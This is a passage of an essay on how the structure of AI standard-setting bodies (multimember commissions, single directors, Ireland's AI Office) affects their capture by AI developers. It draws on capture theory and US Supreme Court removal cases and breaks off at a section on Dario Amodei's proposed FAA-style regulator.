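# How the design of AI standard-setting bodies affects their capture by AI developers

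## What AI standards bodies do and what capture means

AI safety standards specify how developers (the firms that build AI models) should test their models, what safeguards they should add and what they should report. A standard-setting body is any organisation, public or private, that sets such tests, thresholds or practices. Most of its work consists of small technical choices, many of which benefit someone financially.

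A standards body might use a test that scores, from 0 to 100, how far a model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. The body has to pick the score at which a developer must add extra safeguards before release. If a new model scores 60 and the threshold is 50, the developer has to build filters, pay people to monitor use, tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and perhaps launch a few months late. If the threshold is 70, the developer can skip all of that, and people who have never heard of the test bear the extra risk. The developer can also get much the same result without changing the threshold, by persuading the body to allow fewer attempts per question or to test the model without the tools that real users would have.

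The scores are invented, but firms do fight over cutoffs of this kind. Interviewees in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its compute threshold, the amount of computation above which a model counts as advanced. A higher threshold would have left fewer models under the stricter rules.

### Who writes, tests, certifies and enforces

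Choosing a threshold of 50 or 70 is writing a standard. Testing a particular model is a separate job, and so is certifying, which means declaring to regulators or customers that the model or its developer meets the standard. Enforcing means imposing a consequence, such as a fine or a ban on sale, on a developer that falls short. An organisation may do one or several of these jobs. The separation matters for capture because a firm that wants lenient treatment needs to weaken only one of them. A strict threshold achieves little if the developer can choose a friendly tester or if nobody acts on the test result.

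Six bodies do most of this work for advanced AI:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026), which began inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and writes guidance.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.
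- CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards organisations, drafts the technical standards that firms can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.
- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, its worldwide counterpart, writes international AI standards, which bind nobody until a law or a contract adopts them.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests the most capable models and publishes its methods.
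- The Frontier Model Forum, an association that leading developers founded and fund, drafts safety practices for its own members.

Of the bodies on this list, only the AI Office has clear legal power to punish a developer. Developers still have reason to influence the others, because regulators, courts and customers often adopt what they write.

### What counts as capture

Capture happens when the firms that a rule-making body governs steer it away from the public interest and towards their own. People suspected this long before there was a theory of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older.

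The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). The explanation is that a handful of firms stand to gain or lose a great deal from a rule, so they organise and spend money to influence it. The public may lose more in total, but each person loses so little that hardly anyone bothers. *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (Dal Bó, 2006) defines capture broadly as special interests affecting state intervention in any form, and narrowly as monopolies manipulating the agencies that are supposed to control them.

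Dal Bó's broad version is too broad to be much use for judging designs, because it would count a developer that talks a standards body out of a plain mistake. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more. On their definition an industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it directs the rules or their application "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore show three things:

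- an account of the public interest specific enough that someone could prove it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, with that aim, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss criticise a habit of inference that they trace to Stigler, who held that scholars should deduce a regulation's purpose from its effects, and so conclude that it was meant for whoever gained. They repeat the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will nearly always succeed. They cite Olney's letter as weak evidence that scholars have relied on too heavily. The letter proves that an interested lawyer expected the commission to favour the railroads, but not that the commission did so.

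Some famous cases of capture support the theory less well when examined closely. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers attributed this to incumbent stations that wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter report in *Conclusion*, the same volume's closing chapter, that a search of the record found no sign of improper pressure from the stations. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

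So under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a line at 70 that developers are happy with would not prove capture. A critic would need a defensible argument that the line belonged at 50, evidence that the body had moved away from 50, and drafts, minutes or correspondence tying the move to the developers' efforts. This is hard to show when so much influence is private. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, and judge that false accusations are currently the bigger problem. Arguing for where the line belongs is also harder in AI than in most fields, because people disagree about what the rules are for. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Wei and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires a policy outcome against the public interest that was caused by industry influence, but no proof of intent. The looser definition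 seems better for someone designing a new body, who wants to know where pressure will come from, though the stricter one is fairer to an existing body accused of capture.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace it and its agency wholesale. Moss and Carpenter put this as a small piece of arithmetic. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if

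*B* − *K* ≥ η.

Capture is strong when it reverses that verdict:

*B* − *K* − *C* < η, which is the same as *C* > *B* − *K* − η.

Suppose a testing regime brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 40, and η is zero. Capture that destroys 20 of the benefits is weak, because the public still gains 40. Capture that destroys 70 is strong, because the public is 10 worse off than with no regime. Since the test is damage to the public, a body could in principle serve the industry entirely and still be only weakly captured, provided its work left people better off than having no regime. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is nearly everywhere and strong capture is rare. If they are right, evidence that developers have skewed a standard in their favor is usually a reason to repair the body that wrote it, and only occasionally a reason to abolish it.

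### Rules that are too weak and rules that shut out rivals

AI companies can capture a standard by weakening it or by adding requirements that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss call the first corrosive capture and the second entry-barrier capture. An example of the second is a standard that sets its limit at the right level but also requires every developer, regardless of size or risk, to have a testing laboratory that only the largest can afford. Stigler and his followers worried mainly about entry barriers. Moss and Carpenter think pressure to weaken rules is now considerably more common than pressure to extend them, partly because so much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment, where compliance costs money but rarely keeps a competitor out.

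Wei and colleagues' interviews with experts suggest the same about AI. Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all, and only three discussed firms using AI policy to affect competition. One of the three thought developers had no reason to seek protection from competition because they had not yet made AI profitable. Another thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The first argument is much weaker now than in early 2024, because developers now have large businesses to defend.

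A single rule can also produce both results. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law. They would then have no new costs, while their competitors would have to catch up. Dickinson, who is generally sceptical of technology-specific legislation, finds something similar in California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot initiative, relying in part on language from lobbyists that softened its requirements. The remaining compliance costs were easier for large firms to absorb than for small ones.

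The best-known argument that AI safety rules will end up protecting incumbents is the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". The economist Bruce Yandle named it after two groups that favoured bans on Sunday liquor sales, Baptists on moral grounds and bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance of AI, casts safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. In this account, the advocates sincerely want controls and make them respectable. The developers, who know the technology better than legislators do, then shape the details so that the burden falls on smaller rivals, and the moral case spares them the outcry that open self-interest would provoke. R Street also suggests that competition gives developers a reason to seek protection from the state. It puts the fall in quality-adjusted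 prices for generative models at about 80% since 2023, and describes a market in which five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with about ten more close behind.

The theory gives a sound warning about how to write a standard, because a fixed cost that falls equally on every developer will hurt small ones most, regardless of who proposed it or why. It is much weaker as a diagnosis of safety rules in general. It explains why a coalition might form, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard, a motive and a benefit are not enough to show capture. If the Baptists are right about the danger, a rule that also pleases the bootleggers may still serve the public. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, made a similar reply and added that companies challenging the leaders were also asking for government intervention.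 Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some public talk of capture, since it comes from companies and investors whose own interests it serves. An investor who calls a licensing rule "capture" may be right, but may also be seeking corrosive capture.

### Capture by firms and control by politicians

Political pressure can also cause a standards body to fail, and it is easy to blame the industry for the result. The US Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, became a well-known example of capture after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Moss and Carpenter report a study by Christopher Carrigan that found industry influence there, but also found that voters and elected legislators had pushed the agency in a pro-industry direction and given it aims that may have conflicted. They also cite work by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer on mine safety, where political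 appointees measurably affected enforcement beyond the mining companies' influence.

If a newly elected government orders a standards body to stop testing models for some risk, it is exercising political control. The decision may be bad, but voters can punish it, and it is capture only if developers brought it about for their own benefit and at the public's expense. Developers lobby legislators and ministers as well as agencies, so political control and capture will often be hard to separate in practice. They still need separate treatment, because a rule that stops a minister from sacking a body's director does not by itself stop a developer from offering the director a job.

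### How developers exert influence

Wei and colleagues give the fullest account of how AI companies influence policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, with experts from government, research and civil society. Most of the experts worked in the United States, though four interviews covered European and British organisations. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy, then asked for additions and which ones mattered most in AI. The final list has 15 mechanisms in five groups.

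| Group | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy (lobbying, meetings, hearings); procedural obstruction (stalling a committee, repeated lawsuits) |
| Incentive shaping | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; the revolving door (staff moving between firms and government) |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting (steering which problems and measures people discuss); information management (withholding or selecting facts); information overload (flooding officials with submissions) |
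| Cultural capture | Group identity; relationship networks; status (officials deferring to people they look up to) |
| Indirect capture | Academic capture; private regulator capture (influence over auditors and standards bodies); public relations; media capture |

Wei and colleagues report that agenda-setting came up in 15 of their 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10, information management in 9, and status and media capture in 7 each. None of the interviewees thought private threats were in use.

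Agenda-setting is the mechanism that affects standards most directly, because much of standard-setting consists of deciding what to measure. Some experts worried that companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were setting the starting point for regulation before regulators had begun to write any. Another complained that companies treat demographic variety in generated text and images as the main test of AI ethics, though it covers almost none of the problems AI is creating. A third said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else, and that critics who agree to argue there have already lost. A developer that has chosen the test doesn't need to argue about whether the threshold should be 50 or 70.

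The evidence on standards bodies in particular is thinner. Experts thought these bodies were open to capture, mainly because companies can afford to send more people to more meetings, and one suggested that some companies might be deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies. None of them believed industry was trying to get its way by influencing how regulatory institutions were structured, though in early 2024 there was hardly any structure to influence.

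These counts show how many interviews mentioned a mechanism, not how much it changes policy. A subtle but effective form of influence might come up in few interviews because few outsiders see it. Most of the experts also did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* is less cautious. It found 249 cases that fit one of 27 patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles about the negotiations over the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. This is useful evidence that companies often try to exert influence, but a case that fits a pattern still falls some way short of the three things Carpenter and Moss ask for.

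### Why AI safety rules are especially vulnerable

Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), as Dickinson summarises it, argues that AI is more open to capture than most industries because the technology changes fast, the firms know far more about it than their regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

AI changes so quickly that standards soon go out of date, so standards bodies have to keep consulting the people who know what the newest models can do. Those people mostly work for developers. Dickinson distinguishes two gaps in a public body's knowledge. The first is that it may lack technical staff. He cites a 2025 report in which the US Government Accountability Office described a severe shortage of federal employees with AI expertise. Better pay could narrow that gap, but not the second, which is knowledge of the company itself. Even an excellent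 engineer in a government office does not know how a company adjusts its models after release, how its customers behave, or what it gave up to ship on time.

Lobbying figures collected by Wei and colleagues reflect the concentration of resources. The number of lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. According to one interviewee, 77% of senior European Commission figures' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry. Money also buys influence indirectly. University researchers often need a company's computers to study large models, so a supposedly neutral expert advising a standards body may depend on the firm whose model is under discussion.

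Capture can happen without anyone behaving badly. Moss and Carpenter describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which a regulator sincerely pursues the public interest in a complex field, but makes decisions that favour the industry because it has to get its information from the industry. In some cases those decisions may be the best available, if the alternatives are a ban or no rules at all. A standards body might put the line at 70 because developers pressured it, or because developers supplied the only data it had, and the published standard would be the same. More independent board members might help in the first case, but in the second the body needs its own testers and access to the models.

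## The case for a commission of several members

Defenders of the multimember commission mostly worry about capture in which an industry pressures whoever makes the decision. Their usual American model is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. The president appoints its five commissioners to staggered seven-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The statute also let the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, until the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026.

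### How the features work against capture

A developer that wants the pathogen threshold set at 70 instead of 50 has to persuade one person at a single-head agency, and up to three at a five-member commission. Those three will usually have different backgrounds and want different jobs next, so a favour that sways one may not sway another. They also watch each other. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Senator Warren's Proposed Anticorruption Agency Should Be Headed By a Multi-Member Commission* argues that this makes it less likely that a rogue member will corrupt the agency or bow to political influence. The post used this argument against a bill by Senator Elizabeth Warren to create a US anti-corruption agency run by a single director.

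Mark Calabria, then director of financial regulation studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, came to the same view in a 2016 essay. He thinks the best protection against capture is often not to regulate at all, but where a regulation is worth having, he prefers commissions to single directors because they spread the power to decide. He suggests that capture would be more likely if Congress had only one chamber, but this is an intuition, and he compares no actual agencies to support it. The OECD's *The Governance of Regulators* (2014), which advises governments on how to set up regulators, also holds that a board is harder to capture than an individual. It favours boards where decisions have large consequences, draw on several kinds of knowledge or need to stay consistent over time. Decisions about AI thresholds meet all three conditions.

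Staggered terms make a majority slow to change. A developer that helps get an ally appointed gains one vote, and must keep up its influence through several rounds of appointments to gain a majority. According to the anti-corruption post, a president would appoint only one or two members of such a commission, but that depends on term length. The FTC has five seats with seven-year terms, so about 0.7 seats come vacant each year, and a president fills nearly three seats in a four-year term even if nobody leaves early. With ten-year terms, a president would fill two.

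The post also suggests a ban on reappointment, so that members have no reason to try to please the president. But a member of an AI commission who can't stay on will need another job, and few employers pay as well for this expertise as the developers do. A ban on reappointment probably needs to come with a ban on working for a developer for some years afterwards.

Limits on party membership stop the president's party from filling every seat. Members from the other party owe the president little and gain something by exposing a favour to one of his donors. But I expect these limits to protect better against capture by a party than by an industry. If a developer has friends in both parties, all five members of a commission split 3–2 between Republicans and Democrats may still side with it.

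Commissions with an even number of seats can split evenly between parties, and some, such as the Federal Election Commission, have deadlocked on important matters. The Global Anticorruption Blog therefore recommends an odd number of seats.

Members of a commission also have to explain their views to colleagues. Calabria thinks this deliberation helps protect against cognitive capture, in which officials adopt the industry's view of a problem without noticing. He has repeatedly watched industry tilt rules in its favour because the government lawyers who dominated policymaking didn't understand the economics, so he wants more disciplines involved. On an AI commission, a biologist might be the only member to ask what a score of 70 would let somebody do in a laboratory. Some of this deliberation is public, because the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires most federal commissions to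 hold open meetings, with exceptions. Commissioners can get round the law by negotiating through their aides and voting on paper.

Finally, a commissioner who loses a vote can publish a dissent explaining why they disagreed. Legislators and judges have little time and mostly see the finished standard, so they can use a dissent to decide which part of it to examine. Dissents would also help with the problem of proof that Carpenter and Moss raise, because a dissent records what the commission knew and which arguments persuaded the majority. When a single head overrules the staff, no colleague has both access to the file and the right to object publicly.

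### One threshold from draft to dissent

Suppose Congress creates a five-member AI commission, and its staff draft a rule for the pathogen test. Under the draft, any model that scores 50 or more with ten attempts at each question would need extra safeguards before release. Two commissioners favour the draft, one thinks it far too strict, and the chair and one other member are undecided.

Having several commissioners protects against capture only to the extent that they have separate sources of information. A developer can influence the staff's work before it reaches any commissioner, because the staff need the developer's models to test and its data on how people use them. If the developer supplies a version of its model without the tools that real users have, the staff will underestimate the danger and may draft a higher threshold. Five members offer little protection against this, because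 they will all read the same staff memo.

The chair then decides when the draft goes to the members. The developer may ask for a delay until the next generation of models is out, which sounds reasonable and has no downside for the developer. Once the commission publishes the draft, anyone can comment. The developer can submit several hundred pages of technical objections, but biosecurity researchers and smaller rivals can answer them. Calabria credits this notice-and-comment procedure with greatly reducing capture since the 1940s. Single-head agencies have to follow it too, so it doesn't favour either design.

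If a developer needs three votes on a commission and one commissioner already agrees with it, it only has to win over two undecided members, whom it can lobby individually before the vote. If two commissioners already agree, it only has to win over one. Economists have built formal models of what such votes cost, but a simple count is enough to show that the protection a commission offers depends on who already holds the seats.

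The undecided members propose a compromise that raises the threshold to 60 and cuts the number of attempts from ten to three. The cut in attempts may matter more than the new threshold, which looks like a modest concession. A model that scores 65 with ten attempts would be covered by the rule at either threshold, but with three attempts it might score 55 and no longer be covered. The compromise passes by three votes to two.

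The two losing commissioners write a dissent pointing out that the staff chose ten attempts because real users can ask as often as they like, and that the number three first appeared in the developer's comments. A congressional committee can now question the chair about this, and a group with the right to sue can cite the dissent in court. The court will ask whether the commission considered the evidence and gave adequate reasons. At an agency with a single head, the change might have appeared only as a line in a technical annex.

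### What the chair controls

The dissent in this example depends on the losing members having seen the staff's test results. On many American commissions, the chair decides much of what members see. A 1950 reorganisation plan gave the FTC's chair the power to hire and supervise most staff, assign their work and direct spending, within the commission's general policies. The chair therefore has a large say in which engineers write the draft, how much time they get and when the members vote on it.

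The chair also changes faster than the rest of the commission. The FTC's first members elected their own chair, but the president now picks one from among them. Staggered terms did not delay the change when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, he named a new chair on his first day, and the old one resigned a few weeks later, as is customary.

A developer that wins over the chair gets much of what it would get from a friendly single head. The chair can't adopt a threshold of 70 alone, but can often keep a threshold of 50 from coming to a vote. Blocking the vote may be enough for a developer that wants weak rules or none. So a commission protects the public better against a bad new standard than against the absence of a good one. This is a serious weakness if most of the pressure on AI rules is to weaken them. The legal scholars Ganesh Sitaraman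 and Ariel Dobkin, who argue for single directors, reject much of the case for commissions.

A legislature can limit the chair's power without giving up the commission. It could let any two members put a draft on the agenda, give each member a technical adviser whom the chair can't dismiss, and entitle every member to the raw test results. It could also adopt the FTC's original rule and have the members elect the chair. These changes would make the commission slower and more expensive, but its votes would depend less on one person.

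### Removal protection in the United States

Commissioners are less likely to vote against a president's wishes if he can dismiss them for it. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner whom his predecessor had appointed, over policy differences. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It held that Congress could restrict the removal of commissioners because the FTC's duties were "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" and not part of the president's executive power. Congress later created dozens of commissions with similar protection.

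In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the president must be able to dismiss an agency's sole director at will. Congress could still protect the members of some expert commissions from such dismissal. For six years, designers of American agencies therefore had a legal reason to choose a commission, regardless of how well commissions work.

*Trump v. Slaughter* removed that reason. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats, without citing any of the statutory causes for removal. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president, and that the FTC plainly exercises such power. The FTC makes binding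 rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues in federal court.

An AI commission that set binding thresholds and punished developers for missing them would almost certainly fall under this ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) likewise concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect members of commissions that wield executive power. Two possible exceptions remain:

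- **Bodies without executive power.** The Court left room for agencies that help Congress with its own work, and distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress might therefore be able to protect a board that only tests models and reports the results to Congress. The Court declined to say exactly where executive power begins, so this is uncertain.
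- **Bodies with a special history.** In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, a governor of the Federal Reserve kept her post. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' removal protection because of the central bank's distinct history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not let her argue her case. A new AI commission has no such history on either reading.

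The first exception suggests splitting the work between a protected board, which tests models and publishes its findings, and an ordinary agency, which decides what to require. The agency could ignore the board's findings, but it would have to do so publicly.

For a commission with real power, the loss of removal protection weakens the other features too. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that a president can now evade a party limit by dismissing every member of the other party, and can cut fixed terms short at will. He could even dismiss everyone but the chair. She pointed to the FTC, which had two commissioners left when the Court ruled. A developer that loses a vote on a threshold can now try to persuade the White House to replace three commissioners instead of trying to change their votes.

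Roberts answers that independence from the president does not mean independence from politics. It often gives Congress more influence over an agency and leaves voters unsure whom to blame. This is a fair point about capture too, because developers also lobby Congress. But Congress has many members who disagree with each other, which makes it harder to win over than a president, who can dismiss a commissioner alone.

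The Congressional Research Service describes two voting rules that Congress could still use. A quorum rule stops a commission from acting with too few members, and it gives the Senate some leverage because the Senate can refuse to confirm replacements. A supermajority rule can require at least one vote from the minority party. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to change a threshold, a president who dismissed two opponents would have only three allies left, too few to change it. But the law would have to specify four votes rather than four-fifths of the members present, because the three allies could meet a four-fifths requirement on their own.

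These rules limit the president's control, but they can also paralyze the commission, which is often what a developer wants. A supermajority rule protects an existing strict threshold, but it also makes a new one harder to adopt and an existing one harder to tighten when models improve. A legislature might do better to write a strict default into the statute and require the four votes only to relax it.

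The law on removing staff is also unsettled. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* leaves open whether a president may directly remove lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency's leaders. On an AI commission, these officials could include the person who decides how many attempts a model gets at each test question.

### Ireland's AI Office

Ireland has recently set up a board for AI under a different constitution. Its parliament, the Oireachtas, created the AI Office of Ireland in the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* as an independent statutory body with a seven-member board. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment announced the first members on 5 August in *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026). The chair is Mary Doyle, a former senior civil servant, and the others include a law professor,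 a computer scientist, an accountant and an official from the department.

The Act includes several features of the American commission. Three of the first members may serve up to three years and the other four up to four years, so their terms need not all end together. Decisions need a quorum of five and a majority of those voting, and the chair can break a tie. The minister may remove a member only on listed grounds, and only after giving reasons, allowing at least 30 working days for a reply and considering the board's views. One ground is that removal is necessary for the board's "effective and efficient" oversight, which gives some discretion to a minister determined to remove a member. The Act does not limit how many members may come from one party, though it bars sitting members of parliament and local councillors.

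However, the board oversees an office and does not vote on thresholds. The office coordinates the Irish authorities responsible for the EU's AI Act, helps them share information and expertise, advises the minister and promotes AI innovation. Separate market surveillance authorities inspect products and can prohibit them, and independent adjudicators make findings on fines. The EU AI Office has most of the responsibility for the most capable general-purpose models. A developer that captured the Irish board would gain influence over how consistently other bodies apply the rules, but could not change a test.

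The chair also does not run the staff, unlike the chair of the FTC. The staff work under a chief executive, who is not a board member and whom the board can dismiss for incapacity, for misconduct or where the Office's effective performance requires it. This keeps the chair from controlling both the votes and the information behind them, although all seven members depend on the chief executive for that information. The minister also has considerable influence. He could choose the first board and the first chief executive without the independent selection process that the Act requires for later board members. He can also direct the Office to follow government policy on AI in some of its work, including promoting innovation, but not in coordinating the other authorities or deciding on fines.

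Two of the seven members work in business, one at Carne, a financial services company, and the other at Shutterstock, which sells stock images, according to Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland*. Neither company is a frontier developer, but the Act would not bar a frontier developer's employees from membership. Instead, it requires a member with a material interest in a matter to declare it, leave the meeting and not try to influence the decision. If three members had to withdraw from the same matter, the remaining four would be one short of a quorum.

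## The case for a single accountable head

Advocates of a single agency head worry that a commission will act too slowly and that nobody will take the blame when it fails. In a 2019 essay, Ganesh Sitaraman and Ariel Dobkin recommend a single director as the default for new American agencies. They treat the number of people who lead an agency and those people's independence from the president as separate choices, though lawyers usually discuss them together. *Trump v. Slaughter* has since settled much of the question of independence for agencies with executive power, but Congress can still choose the number of heads.

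### Speed, deliberation and blame

Sitaraman and Dobkin think a single director is better than a commission at getting an agency to do what its statute requires. Defenders of commissions often concede this, but reply that a commission's slowness protects people from an overbearing government. Sitaraman and Dobkin call that reply a fallacy, and it seems especially weak for AI safety, where delay usually benefits developers. If a commission bargains for eight months over whether the pathogen threshold should be 50 or 60, developers can keep releasing models under the old rule, or under none.

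The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010 with a single director, gives some support to the argument about speed. According to American Banker's *What the CFPB commission debate is really about*, the bureau finished all its rules under that year's financial reform law on time, while hiring its staff from scratch. The five-seat National Labor Relations Board, according to the same article, never had a full set of Senate-confirmed members between 2003 and 2013, and sometimes had too few to act. An agency can meet every deadline with weak rules, though, so this is evidence about speed, not capture. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Single Director Not Commission Should Head Consumer Financial Agency* (2010) claimed that one director would be freer of industry influence, but this was a consumer group's prediction about an agency that did not yet exist.

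Sitaraman and Dobkin accept that deliberation and published dissents can do some good, but they think defenders of commissions greatly overvalue both, partly by ignoring how polarised American parties have become. A dissent alerts Congress and the courts to a problem only if dissents are fairly unusual. If two Republicans dissent every time three Democrats pass something important, a congressional committee learns little from the next dissent that it couldn't have guessed from the members' parties.

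Nancy Nord, a Republican who served on the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, described much the same thing in a 2012 article for the Cato Institute. When the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans, the Democrats decided policy among themselves and then told the Republicans. Nord and her Republican colleague attached statements to votes and started blogs to publicise their objections, but won only on side issues. Members rarely crossed party lines on contested matters. One member who did so recanted later, after what Nord calls a concerted effort by forces outside the commission.

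Nord proposed replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Cost-benefit analysis, White House review of draft rules, public comment and the courts would guard against bad decisions. She had served on the commission, but she was in the minority during the period she criticises most. She complained that the majority imposed costly rules without weighing the costs, not that it was soft on manufacturers.

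Nord's account also includes a case where shared power worked. For a time the commission had only two members, Nord and a Democrat, and could act only when they agreed. They issued more than 25 rules and other significant actions in nine months, which she calls extraordinary for the agency. She still distrusts forced agreement, because a later commission with four members mostly put off the hardest questions. When it split 2–2 on one proposal, the Democrats waited until they had a 2–1 majority and brought the proposal back without addressing the objections.

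The history of the Federal Election Commission also suggests that polarisation matters more than the number of seats. In an article published by the Campaign Legal Center, a former commissioner recalls members of both parties voting to enforce the law against their own side. He thinks the commission no longer works as intended, although each party still has three seats. His account supports Sitaraman and Dobkin's doubts about commissions in a polarised country, but those doubts apply less where parties still cooperate.

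Blame is easier to assign when one person decides. If three commissioners pass a weak compromise on the pathogen test and someone then makes a pathogen with a model that escaped the test, each commissioner can say that the compromise was needed to get any rule at all. Nord writes that on a commission, a bad rule "is always an orphan". A single director who made the same change would bear the blame alone.

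Many commissions may already be dominated by one head who isn't clearly responsible for their decisions. Phillips (2024), in *The Inadvertent Creation of Strong-Chair Commissions*, argues that chairs are the principal policymakers at American commissions and very rarely lose a vote, although Congress never intended this. Feinstein and Zaring (2024), in *Disappearing Commissioners*, describe commissions turning into "one-person bands" as chairs take control and other members resign, and they suspect the two trends are connected. Dismissing members without cause could concentrate power further. Levin (2026), in *The Particular Dangers of Slaughter's Impact on the FCC*, sees little difference between a single administrator and a Federal Communications Commission with members from only one party, though he thinks there are ways to avoid that outcome. A legislature unwilling to limit the chair's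 power may do better to appoint one head openly, so that people at least know whom to hold responsible.

### Whether commissions are easier to capture

Sitaraman and Dobkin are more cautious in their last claim, that industry might capture commissions more than it does single-director agencies. They point out that Congress designed the early commissions to decide cases, as courts do, while modern agencies mostly write general rules. This matters for capture because a case normally has two opposing sides, each with a reason to expose the other's weak evidence. But a rule on pathogen testing may attract thousands of pages from developers who all want the threshold at 70, and very little from anyone who wants it at 50.

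Their point about blame leads to the same conclusion, since a commissioner who does a developer a favour shares the responsibility with everyone else who voted for it. A developer may also find it easier to get an ally onto a commission than into a directorship, because few people notice who fills a commission's fourth seat.

These arguments for a single head are not decisive. A developer's ally would have only one vote on a board, but as director could change the threshold alone. Blame also deters favours only if people notice them. Everyone would know whom to blame for a disaster that killed thousands, but few would notice a director making a small change to a test. Most capture of AI standards would probably take this less visible form, which a single accountable head does least to prevent.

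Some evidence comes from European telecoms. Bergman and Fredén (2023), in *Collegiality and efficiency in bureaucracy*, used a survey of regulators in 33 countries to find out whether one director general or a more collegial body made the decisions. They then compared the answers with the share of households that had broadband. They analysed two markets separately:

- In mobile broadband, a few similar operators want much the same things from the regulator.
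- In fixed broadband, the dominant firm has to let rivals use its network at regulated prices, so it wants high prices and they want low ones.

Bergman and Fredén found higher mobile take-up in countries where a director general, rather than a board, made the regulator's decisions, after controlling for the judicial system and for social and economic conditions. They found no such advantage in fixed broadband. They explain the difference by whether firms' interests align. Firms with shared interests all give the regulator information slanted the same way, so it needs a forceful head who will resist them. When firms disagree, they correct each other's claims, and a board with several viewpoints can make good use of the argument.

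Broadband take-up is a very indirect measure of capture, and Bergman and Fredén call their explanation tentative. Countries that choose director generals may also differ in ways the statistics don't account for. The comparison between markets helps a little, because a country that simply had better government should have done better in both markets.

AI resembles the mobile market on some questions and the fixed market on others. Most developers would save money if the threshold went from 50 to 70, so a regulator can expect one-sided evidence about that change. Developers disagree more about rules for models whose weights anyone can download, and about fixed testing costs that only large firms can afford. If Bergman and Fredén are right, a single head is most useful on questions where developers agree. But the head must be willing to oppose them, and putting one person in charge doesn't guarantee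 that.

### Amodei's proposal and Boeing

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei called for an AI regulator modelled on agencies like the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Amodei runs Anthropic, so the regulator would govern his own company. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He used to favour laws that only required developers to disclose their tests and safety procedures, because the risks were still unclear, but he now thinks the risks have arrived.

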